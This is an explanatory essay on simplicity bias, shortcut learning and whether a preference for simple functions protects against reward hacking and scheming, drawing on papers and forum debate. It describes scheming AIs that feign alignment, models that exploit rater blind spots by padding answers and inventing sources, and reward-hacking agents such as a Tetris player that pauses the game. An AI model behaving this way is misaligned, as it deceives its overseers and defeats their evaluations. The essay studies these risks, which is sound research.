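# Shortcut solutions and whether simplicity bias favors loopholes

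## What simplicity bias, shortcuts and exploits are

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to fit data with simple functions when complex ones would fit as well. A large network can fit the same training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless answers on new inputs. In practice, networks usually learn one of the useful ways, and many researchers attribute this largely to simplicity bias. But the simplest function that fits the examples may not be the one the designers intended. Some writers on AI risk expect the bias to keep AI systems away from elaborate ways of gaming their training, while others expect it to steer them toward simple ones.

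### Waterbirds and landbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a set of images called Waterbirds to study how classifiers go wrong in this way (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land, so only 56 images showed a waterbird on land.

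The training signal is the labels, ratings or rewards that training actually uses. Here it was the two labels, which were correct. The intended solution is the function the designers wanted the model to learn, which here was to tell the birds apart by their bodies. The background is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A feature's predictivity is how well it alone predicts the label in the training data. The background's predictivity was high, since someone who looked only at the background would get 95% of the training images right.

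Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images, weighted to match the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds, was 97.3%. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%, while random guessing would get 50%.

They did not examine which pixels the network used, so its reliance on the background is an inference from the gap between groups. The gap could also arise because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one in the training images, which might lead a network to favor the more common label. A second run from the same paper suggests that this explanation is insufficient. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%. Classifying by background alone would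 give similar figures, 95% and 0%, while always choosing "landbird" would give an average below 80%. With longer training, accuracy on the worst group rose to 60.0%, so the finished network probably also used the bird to some extent.

A rule like the early one is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. They start with every possible rule and discard those that fail on the training examples. They then discard those that fail on new examples from the same source. These rules have overfitted, meaning they depend on accidents of particular training examples. Shortcuts and the intended solution both remain, and only test data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish them. In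 terms of cues, a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue no longer predicts the label.

Sagawa and colleagues added their cue deliberately, but other cues enter a dataset by accident while people assemble it, and some reveal the answer directly. If a hospital numbered its patients in order of diagnosis and left the numbers in the files, a classifier could infer the illness from the number. This is usually called data leakage, which means that the data or test setup contains information about the answer that would be absent in real use.

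### When the signal itself is wrong

The Waterbirds labels were correct, but the network found a poor way of reproducing them. An exploit, or loophole, is a solution that scores well because the training signal is wrong about it. For example, suppose a company trains a language model on human ratings, and a hurried rater gives high marks to answers that look thorough because they are long, neatly laid out and full of references, without checking the references. A model that pads its answers and makes up sources will then get high marks it doesn't deserve.

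In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Getting high reward through an exploit is called reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues describe an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game, which kept it from losing. They classify this as shortcut learning, but whether shortcuts and exploits are the same phenomenon is a separate question.

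The hurried rater who gives longer answers better marks is making a systematic evaluator error, a mistake that follows a rule and that a learner can therefore predict from the input. If the same rater occasionally hit the wrong key, that would be an idiosyncratic evaluator error, which follows no rule a learner could use. Exploits also differ in how difficult they are. Padding an answer is easy, since it only skips the work of finding things out. An extreme exploit requires modeling or manipulating the evaluator, as when a system works out who is rating it, predicts that person's blind spots and writes to exploit them. Most of the worry about loopholes in AI safety concerns extreme exploits, and people who hope simplicity bias will help mostly think such behavior is too complicated for training to find.

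### Evidence that the bias exists

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested untrained networks for simplicity bias. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can combine in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. The researchers set its parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function turned up. Some functions turned up far more often than others, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means roughly that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This agrees with a bound from information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where P(f) is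 the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description, and a and b do not depend on f. Each extra bit of description lowers the maximum probability by a constant factor. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with random parameters to label 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection.

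In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) followed networks during training rather than relying on random draws. SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that each reduce the error on a handful of examples. They compared the network at each stage with a linear classifier, which only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and measured how much of the network's success in predicting the labels the linear classifier's answers explained. On one CIFAR-10 task the share was 0.80 when the network had caught up with the linear classifier. For a random classifier of the same accuracy it was 0.31, so the overlap did not arise only because both were often right. Later in training the network outperformed the linear classifier but kept what the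 two had in common, even after it had fitted every training example. The pattern was similar, though less clean, when they compared a deeper convolutional network with shallow ones. Nakkiran and colleagues say they do not know the right measure of the complexity that grows during training.

Neither result shows that the bias is why networks do well on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias. Networks that use the tanh activation function lose some of their simplicity bias when their initial parameters are spread more widely, so the researchers could compare a strongly biased and a weakly biased network of the same architecture. They trained both on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the function to be learned was simple, the strongly biased network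 made far fewer errors. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. The weakly biased network was still heavily biased toward simple functions, giving the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and there were enough complex functions to outweigh this bias. Experiments with MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 showed the same qualitative pattern.

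Together this is good evidence for a real and useful bias in networks of modest size, but weaker evidence about the largest current systems. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from other biases that the training procedure adds. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text, and found that even measuring the bias there is hard. Existing measures track how much a model's output changes as its input changes, and may not distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. How much simplicity helps also seems to depend on the task. Using their own measure, based on sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, Chang and colleagues found that a stronger bias went with better results on images unlike the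 training data, but less resistance to direct adversarial attacks, in which someone computes small changes to an image that make the model fail.

### Three meanings of "simple"

The studies above differ in what they measure. Valle Pérez et al. and Mingard et al. count a function as simple if it has a short description. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis, or to specify data given a hypothesis. An idealized learner has a simplicity prior if it prefers hypotheses with short descriptions before seeing any data. Much of the theoretical argument is about such learners, which real networks approximate at best.

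Nakkiran and colleagues measure something closer to how quickly training reaches a function, which depends on the learner as well as the function. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with small images of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (moons have fewer), or location. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned the location rule. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would prevent the shortcut. A feature's availability is how easily a given network extracts it from the input. Location was highly available to the fully connected network and would be far less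 available to a convolutional one, even though the images are the same.

The example also shows that the rule with the shortest description may not be the one a network learns fastest. "The one with fewer white pixels is the moon" is shorter, at least in English, than a rule that pairs opposite corners, but the network learned the corner rule.

In a third sense, a procedure is simple if it takes few steps to carry out. Jürgen Schmidhuber built running time into a measure of simplicity in 2002 with his "speed prior", which the preprint of Mingard and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) lists in its references. A procedure with a short description can still take a long time to run. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation fits on a page, but no computer could finish running it. A table of stored answers takes up far more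 space but responds at once. The distinction hardly matters in an image classifier of fixed size, because ResNet50 does the same amount of arithmetic whether it relies on the bird or the lake. It matters more for a system that can vary how much computation it uses on a problem. "Write whatever this rater will score highest" is a very short instruction, but following it to the letter might require a detailed simulation of the rater. That extreme exploit could therefore count as simple in the first sense but not in the third.

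So the claim that training favors simple solutions says little until we know which meaning of simplicity is intended and what the competing solutions are. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) hold that all shortcuts are simple, and they propose distrusting any very simple solution to a hard problem. It doesn't follow that all simple solutions are shortcuts, nor do they claim this. The intended solution can be simple too, as it was for the targets on which the strongly biased networks did best. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. They call the bias a "double-edged sword" because it can keep a network relying on the background color, but can also keep it from learning a more complex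 cue that is just as unreliable. When does a preference for simple fits select the intended solution, and when does it select a shortcut or an exploit?

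## The argument that simplicity protects against exploits, and the objection from shortcuts

One answer to that question is reassuring. Its defenders seldom lay it out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Many different functions fit any set of training data, and most of them behave badly on new inputs.
2. Training doesn't choose among them evenly. It strongly prefers simple functions.
3. An extreme exploit needs extra machinery, such as a model of the evaluator and special rules for when to behave well.
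4. So training will settle on something more ordinary.

Most of the debate has been about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its trainers' aims so that it can pursue other aims later. Scheming is an extreme exploit because the system scores well through a pretense its evaluators can't detect, and it has to model them to keep the pretense up.

### Counting functions

The protective argument developed largely as a reply to what the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). According to the counting argument, a system needs fairly specific goals to behave well for the right reasons, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, because behaving well during training is a sensible way to pursue nearly any goal later. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that get high reward, so, other things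 equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network that has learned to add must give particular answers to new problems, while one that has only memorized its training problems can give any answers. There are therefore far more memorizers, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce one. Belrose and Pope did the calculation for a network that an earlier research team had trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right, and the share of those that also get half of the other problems right was too small for standard software to compute.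 But networks trained on such problems do learn to answer new ones.

Networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, even though the bad networks' parameters were quite close to those it found. So the explanation for why ordinary networks generalize well has to lie in how training selects among the functions that fit the data.

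Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability unless you have a reason to favor one. The result depends on how you list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk.

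The post's author concludes that we should study the selection process, and gives a biological example in the discussion below the post. Of all the DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. A critic in the same discussion replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of listing the possibilities, unless you build in very specific information. That may be true, but training does build in specific information, and the dispute is about how much and which.

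Simplicity bias is one proposal about what the process favors. Zack M. Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, defends it in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, though he dislikes much else about the essay. He argues that if networks favor simple functions, we can't infer that training will go wrong merely because many functions fit the data. He compares this to a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. But he says in the same discussion that alignment may still be hard, because the simplest way of generalizing need not be the one we want. In support, he cites a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who holds that human raters make regular, predictable errors.

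### How much extra machinery an exploit needs

Belrose and Pope go further than Davis, putting the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue in part that neural networks are poorly suited to scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, they write, and a shallow network would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could misbehave without being caught.

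They give these points only a few sentences, and both seem weaker for language models. Adding "not" to a question often reverses the correct answer, and language models can handle that change. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for each new piece of text, so it can follow a much longer chain of steps than a single pass allows.

A thought experiment in the same essay supports the machinery premise better. A hospital's planning system generates many plans with a language model, scores each with a classifier trained on past plans to estimate the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Belrose and Pope expect it to pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the administration into canceling all surgery. The classifier has learned simple features that distinguished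 risky plans from safe ones in the past, and a plan full of cleaning procedures looks safer by those features than a blackmail plot does.

Endless cleaning is an exploit, because the plan gets an excellent score while the patients go untreated. It is reasonable to argue that optimizing for a learned score need not lead to scheming, but the example suggests at most that exploits will tend to be simple.

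Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives another argument against the machinery premise in the comments. He agrees that effective deception requires long-term planning and is therefore unlikely in a weak system. But people who worry about scheming have powerful systems in mind, which by assumption can already plan and deceive. If training had to produce a planner with a good model of people for ordinary tasks, a schemer needs little extra machinery, because it can use those same abilities on its evaluators. Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thinks the difference might be tiny.

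An exploit that earns more reward than honest behavior fits the training signal better, so simplicity bias would have to outweigh that advantage to favor honesty. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in the *Appendices* to her essay on how AI systems could take over, makes this reply to people who think honesty is the simpler policy because a liar must maintain two sets of beliefs. She allows that simplicity might decide the matter if honesty earned almost as much reward, but she expects it to earn significantly less because human evaluators have large blind spots and biases. She also notes that undercover agents lie when their lives depend on it, even though people find lying hard.

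Cotra's reply seems logically correct, but how much it matters depends on how much more reward the best exploit offers than honest behavior, and on how much additional reward it takes to overcome a given difference in simplicity. Neither side has measured these quantities.

### Simple does not mean safe

A commenter who argued with Davis questioned why we should like what training finds, even if it finds the simplest function that fits the data. He claims that among functions that fit the data well, the unwanted ones vastly outweigh the wanted ones, even when each is weighted by its simplicity.

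Davis replies that this would also rule out systems that work, such as image classifiers, speech synthesizers and chat assistants. Chat assistants even follow instructions in other languages, though their instruction training was in English. He also cites a game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. The problem went away when the researchers varied the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training episodes. The agent learned none of the vast number of strange rules that would also have fit those few episodes but failed elsewhere.

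This is good evidence against the idea that training chooses arbitrarily among the rules that fit the data. It is less reassuring about simplicity, because before the change a preference for simple rules would have favored "go right". The designers got the behavior they wanted after they noticed the coincidence and removed it. That remedy would not work on an error shared by every rater, since no training episode would contradict it.

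Byrnes argues that simplicity can favor a bad goal even without a coincidence in the data. He imagines a system whose goal is a line of text. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". If nothing follows "is", the system reads whatever random bits are stored there and adopts those as its goal. The short specification therefore covers a huge number of goals, nearly all of which we wouldn't want. Counting and simplicity are then two descriptions of the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. The training data can't rule out these goals if a capable system with any of them would behave well during training in order to pursue it later.

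Davis was first inclined to rate the essay +9 but lowered that to +1 because of this comment. He also said he had been assuming that networks penalize long computations as well as long descriptions. Byrnes doubts that his picture fits simple game-playing agents and is unsure whether it fits current language models. His picture requires a system that understands its training and makes plans that extend beyond it.

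### Carlsmith's estimate of the savings

Some people therefore use simplicity to argue that scheming is likely. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has treated a model's complexity as the sum of the complexity of its world knowledge, its planning method and its goal. If all capable models share the first two, their complexity differs only because of their goals. A non-schemer needs a goal that leads to high reward, and that goal may be complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training can select the simplest one.

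Belrose and Pope dismiss this with another parody. A network that overfits could do something trivial outside its training set, such as always answering zero, so by the same reasoning overfitting should be simpler than learning to add. This parody is weaker than their first. To describe a function that adds correctly on 992 training problems and answers zero everywhere else, you have to specify which of the 100 million problems are the exceptions. If the researchers drew them at random, that takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition takes. A schemer doesn't obviously need such a list, so the argument about goals needs a separate answer.

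Carlsmith tried to estimate how much a schemer's simpler goal could save. He prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for it, because the length of a computer program depends on the programming language. Counting parameters also suggests a plausible reason why training would favor simplicity, since the network can use the parameters it saves to raise reward in other ways.

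His first estimate assumes a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 of them. Honesty then takes up at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, the saving would be 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

But a schemer would have to understand honesty anyway, because it has to know what its trainers want. It therefore saves only the difference between the number of parameters needed to make one known concept its goal and the number needed for another. To estimate that difference, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become a goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each its own label. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a label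 of roughly average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

A 50-bit saving is small if simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity. Under an idealized simplicity prior, however, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the saving would multiply the odds in favor of the simpler goal by about 10^15. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues tested has the same exponential form as that prior, but it is only an upper limit for untrained networks, and its constants could make the effect much weaker.

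The protective argument faces the same uncertainty. If 50 parameters are too few to matter, the parameters needed to apply an existing model of people to a rater may also be too few to matter. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need additional parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. If even small differences in complexity matter a lot, simplicity might strongly prevent scheming or strongly encourage it, depending on whether this reasoning takes more parameters than the simpler goal saves.

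Carlsmith has other reasons for giving the simplicity argument limited weight. If training selected hard for the simplest long-term goal, it should produce systems with bizarre goals unrelated to their training. An agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize the amount of hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal available, and Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. You could reply that concepts prominent in training become easier to use as goals, but that would also help the goal the designers intended. And if networks prefer simple functions because simple theories tend to be true, it is unclear why the preference should extend to goals, which don't describe anything. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but the difference may be quite small.

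### A pure simplicity prior could favor extreme exploits

In theory, a learner that selected only for short descriptions might even favor the most elaborate exploits. The standard idealization of such a learner is Solomonoff induction. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, and combines the programs' predictions according to those weights. It ignores how long the programs take to run.

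Carlsmith describes the resulting worry in a footnote. A very short program could simulate a universe with simple physical laws. If it ran for long enough, intelligent beings might develop inside, understand their situation, and produce the expected output as part of a plan to break out. The program would then be one of the shortest descriptions of the data while containing schemers. Belrose and Pope trace this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Because of it, some people who fear deceptive AI are glad that real networks don't implement a pure simplicity prior.

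Carlsmith is skeptical that such arguments should get much weight, if any. Belrose and Pope object that nobody could build a learner that uses Solomonoff induction, and that neural networks look nothing like one. Solomonoff induction also has a mathematical guarantee. Given enough data, it predicts about as well as any computable method, so a program that sacrifices accuracy to gain influence eventually loses its weight. The guarantee doesn't determine how much data is enough in a particular case.

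The simulated universe is weak evidence about present networks, but it shows an ambiguity in the protective argument. The universe is simple to describe but would take an enormous amount of computation to run. When people say that an exploit needs extra machinery, they often mean extra computation, as Byrnes does. But the evidence that networks prefer simple functions mostly concerns short descriptions and early learning. The protective argument needs a single sense of "simple" in which networks prefer simple functions and extreme exploits are complex.

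### The objection from shortcuts

The replies so far are mostly about systems that nobody can examine yet. Another objection starts from networks that people have already trained and tested:

1. In much training data, a spurious cue predicts the right answer about as well as the feature the designers care about.
2. A rule based on the cue is often simpler for the network than the intended solution.
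3. Training prefers simple functions.
4. So training often settles on the cue.
5. The ratings and rewards that train AI systems contain similar regularities, including raters' systematic errors, so the same preference will often lead to exploits.

The objection takes its premise that networks prefer simple functions from the protective argument, so anyone who relies on that preference as a safeguard has already accepted this part of the objection. The rest of the objection needs examples to support it. In Waterbirds, the network at first classified birds almost entirely by their backgrounds. Cotra cites an agent that learned to find a gem in a maze, where the gem was always yellow during training. When the agent later had to choose between gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects.

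Such cases count against the protective argument only if simplicity was responsible. If a cue predicted the label better than the intended feature did, any learner fitting the data would use the cue, with or without a simplicity bias. Waterbirds avoids this problem fairly well, because the background predicted the labels less well than the bird did. The network still learned the background first, presumably because it was easier to learn.

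The objection also needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the result. If we call yellow simpler than the shape of a gem only because the agent learned yellow, we haven't explained why it learned yellow. Carlsmith makes a related complaint about discussions in which "simple" just means "probable". Researchers could measure how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature on its own, or how few parameters the network needs to learn it, and then predict which feature the network will use when both are available.

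A few failures show that simplicity bias can select the wrong rule, but researchers have good reason to look for failures and publish them, which may make them seem more common than they are. Belrose and Pope point out that deep learning wouldn't be economically useful if networks didn't usually generalize as people want. This is a fair point about the average case, but it is weaker for failures that nobody would notice, because a product can sell well while relying on a cue that its users never see fail.

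If the protective argument claims that training will produce what the designers intended, shortcuts are direct evidence against it. If it claims only that training will avoid extreme exploits, the Waterbirds network is no counterexample, and may even be mild evidence in its favor, because the network learned an easy cue from the background and did not model Sagawa and her colleagues or try to fool them. To threaten this narrower claim, the objection would have to show that modeling the evaluator can itself become the easy solution, which could happen in a system that already understands people well, or after designers have closed off every simpler exploit. It would also have to show that what networks do with correct labels is evidence of what they do with mistaken rewards.

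### Evidence that would decide between the sides

Cotra describes an experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing red. They would then choose a training procedure that should reward using that ability, perhaps by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. Before training, they would predict a specific different behavior, such as approaching purple objects, because gradient descent more naturally produces that behavior. One correct prediction would mean little, but many in different domains would show that researchers understand when training favors a more natural strategy over one that earns more reward. The argument that simplicity protects against exploits requires training to pass over exploits in the same way.

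In 2022, Cotra doubted that she could learn much from experiments on the models of the time. She compared running them to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether humans would conquer the aliens' planet. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison is now somewhat weaker.

The most informative experiments on shortcuts would give a network two features that predict the label equally well, one of which is simpler by a measure fixed in advance. If the network usually relies on the simpler feature, whether or not it is the intended one, then simplicity bias in itself favors neither intended solutions nor shortcuts, and the outcome depends on the data. If the network often relies on the intended feature even when it is more complex, something other than simplicity is helping, and defenders of the simplicity argument would need to find out what it is.

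Testing exploits requires a different design, because exploits and honest strategies earn different rewards. Researchers could train a model with an evaluator that has a known flaw, so that an honest strategy, a simple exploit and an extreme exploit are all possible. By varying how much more reward the exploits earn, they could measure how large the gap must be before training produces an exploit instead of the honest strategy. They could then fix the flaw behind the simple exploit and see whether the model returns to honest work or starts to model the evaluator. The most important comparison is between small and large models. If the protective argument is right, extreme exploits should require a large reward gap even in very capable models. If Byrnes is right that capable models already have the capabilities that extreme exploits need, the necessary gap should shrink as models improve.

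## Theory: when the simplest good fit is the intended solution

What a network learns must also depend on how well a solution fits the data, because the simplest function gives the same answer to every input and networks rarely learn it. A theory of when simplicity bias helps therefore has to specify how much better a complicated solution must fit the data for a network to learn it instead of a simple one.

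### Paying for a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues take their answer from an idea in information theory called the minimum description length principle. Suppose you want to send a colleague the labels for N images that she already has. If there are two equally common labels, you could send one bit for each image. You could also send her a rule for predicting the labels, followed by only the information she needs to correct its predictions. The length of that message is

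total cost = L(p) + the sum over all examples of −log2 p(y | x)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule assigns to the actual label y of the input x. A label takes no bits to encode if the rule predicts it with certainty, one bit if the rule assigns it a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits if the probability is 1/1,000.

Even the best possible predictor may be unsure about some labels. That part of the cost is the same whichever rule you send, so it can't affect the choice. On average, the rest comes to

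L(p) + N × D(p)

where D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that you pay for using p instead of the best possible predictor. You pay L(p) once, but you pay D(p) again for every example. A short, inaccurate rule therefore gives the shortest message when there are few examples, and a long, accurate rule does when there are many. If A is the shorter rule and B the more accurate one, B takes over once

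N > [L(B) − L(A)] / [D(A) − D(B)]

An idealized learner that picks the shortest message will change its solution as the data grow, even though its simplicity prior stays the same.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the intended solution takes 5,000 bits to describe and predicts every label, while a shortcut takes 500 bits and predicts 95% of them. A learner that relies on the shortcut should give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95. Encoding a label then takes 0.074 bits when the answer is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.286 bits on average. The intended solution takes 4,500 more bits to describe, so its total is smaller only after 4,500/0.286, or about 15,700 examples. If the shortcut also predicted every label, neither solution would need any bits to encode the labels, and the shortcut would have the smaller total however much data you collected.

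The background in Waterbirds also matched the label in 95% of training images. By the same calculation, a learner relying on it would need about 1,370 bits to identify the exceptions among the 4,795 training images. A learner that minimized description length would use the birds instead only if describing how waterbirds and landbirds differ took at most 1,370 bits more than describing how water and land differ. It probably takes more for a learner that starts with no idea what a bird looks like.

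In these examples the intended solution is the complex one, so more data help. Marty and colleagues also consider the opposite case, where the intended solution is fairly simple and a more complex one fits better. Suppose a classifier is trained on bird photographs from several nature reserves, each with its own mix of species, and small details of the vegetation reveal the reserve. A classifier that uses only the birds can't reliably identify the blurred ones. Using the vegetation to identify the reserve as well would improve its accuracy, but this solution is more complex, and its predictions for blurred birds will be unreliable in a reserve that wasn't in the training data. With a moderate amount of data, the extra accuracy doesn't outweigh the longer description, so simplicity bias favors using only the birds. With enough data, the extra accuracy does outweigh it, and the classifier learns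 to use the reserve too.

In some cases, therefore, the learner adopts the intended solution only with an intermediate number of examples. With fewer it uses a crude shortcut, and with more it uses an elaborate one. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting training data could then make a model more reliable.

### When the labels contain mistakes

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator supplies the labels and sometimes gets them wrong. If the illustration has no spurious cue but the evaluator mislabels 2% of cases, the intended solution fails to predict those labels, and encoding these errors takes 0.141 bits per example.

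Suppose first that these are systematic errors and that a 300-bit rule predicts all of them. Adding the rule to the 5,000-bit intended solution saves 0.141 bits per example, so it shortens the total message after about 2,100 examples. If the only other option is to send every label at one bit each, the intended solution on its own never gives the shortest message. Sending the labels is shortest below 5,300 examples, and the intended solution plus the error rule is shortest above that. The learner therefore learns the task and the evaluator's systematic errors at the same time.

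If the errors are idiosyncratic, the learner would have to list them to fit them. Picking out 2% of N examples takes about 0.141 × N bits, which is almost exactly what the list would save. Listing the errors therefore gives no net saving, however large the dataset. If you put the 95% shortcut back, random errors still make the difference in accuracy between it and the intended solution less clear. The intended solution then needs about 20,700 examples to beat the shortcut, instead of 15,700.

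The problem is worse if a 2,000-bit rule reproduces every label the evaluator gives, including the mistakes. This would happen with the hurried rater if the marks depended entirely on an answer's length, layout and number of references, and these happened to agree with its quality 98% of the time. The rule is shorter than the intended solution and fits the labels better, so it beats the intended solution at any N, and more ratings from the same person widen the gap. The outcome would change only if a better evaluator labeled cases that the rule gets wrong.

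The same calculation applies to an extreme exploit. Suppose a learner could predict the 2% of errors only by simulating the evaluator, and describing the simulation took 20,000 bits. Including the simulation would shorten the total description only after about 141,000 examples. If the 300-bit rule predicted the same errors, the total description would always be shorter with that rule than with the simulation. A preference for short descriptions therefore gives some protection against extreme exploits, but only while data are scarce or an exploit with a shorter description predicts the same errors.

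Strictly, this calculation covers only the prediction of labels. It applies most directly to reward models, networks that learn to predict human ratings and then supply the rewards for training another system. How far real evaluators' mistakes follow short rules is an empirical question.

### A test with digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks change solutions where the theory predicts. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image belonged to one of two groups, called environments. In one environment, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colors were reversed. A column of pixels at the right edge could also hold a watermark, drawn at random from a set of patterns used only in that image's environment.

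To create a simple shortcut, they left out the informative watermarks and put 75% of the images in one environment. The color then predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always did. Networks trained on few images relied on the color, and those trained on more relied on the digit.

For the opposite case, they divided the images evenly between the environments, so that color alone did not predict the label. They flipped 15% of the labels at random, then chose the colors to match the resulting labels. They used 50 watermark patterns for each environment. A network that recognized the watermark could decode the color and predict every label, including the flipped ones, but it had to memorize 100 patterns. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more data. Marty and colleagues treat the watermark as a cue to the environment,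 but the setup also resembles an evaluator whose mistakes follow a complicated rule, because the cues that networks use when they have enough data also predict the wrong labels.

To predict when the switch would occur, the researchers had to estimate L(p), the total extra loss that a network incurs before it reaches its final accuracy. This is the area between the network's learning curve and the curve's final level. They shuffled all the features except one, trained networks on more and more examples, and measured how quickly the predictions improved. From these measurements they calculated the dataset size at which two solutions would have equal total loss. They then trained new networks on the features together and found the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

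The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations. The points also lay close to the line of exact agreement, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because the correlation could be high even if every prediction were too low by the same factor. Making the color less reliable led to an earlier switch to the digit, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark.

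The objection from shortcuts needed a test like this, but the measure of simplicity makes the prediction partly circular. A feature counts as simple if this type of network can learn it from few examples, and the prediction is that networks with few examples will use simple features. Learning speeds measured separately didn't have to predict which feature the network uses when both are present, but the experiment found that they do. It doesn't show, however, that quickly learned features have short descriptions in any sense independent of the network.

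The experiment was also small, with networks of two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because the method requires training a network from scratch many times. The theory assumes that each solution uses a separate set of features, so the learner drops one set entirely when it switches to another. The real networks blended the features and shifted gradually around the predicted point. In ordinary data, where many features overlap and each only partly predicts the label, there may be no clear switch to predict.

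### What gradient descent learns first

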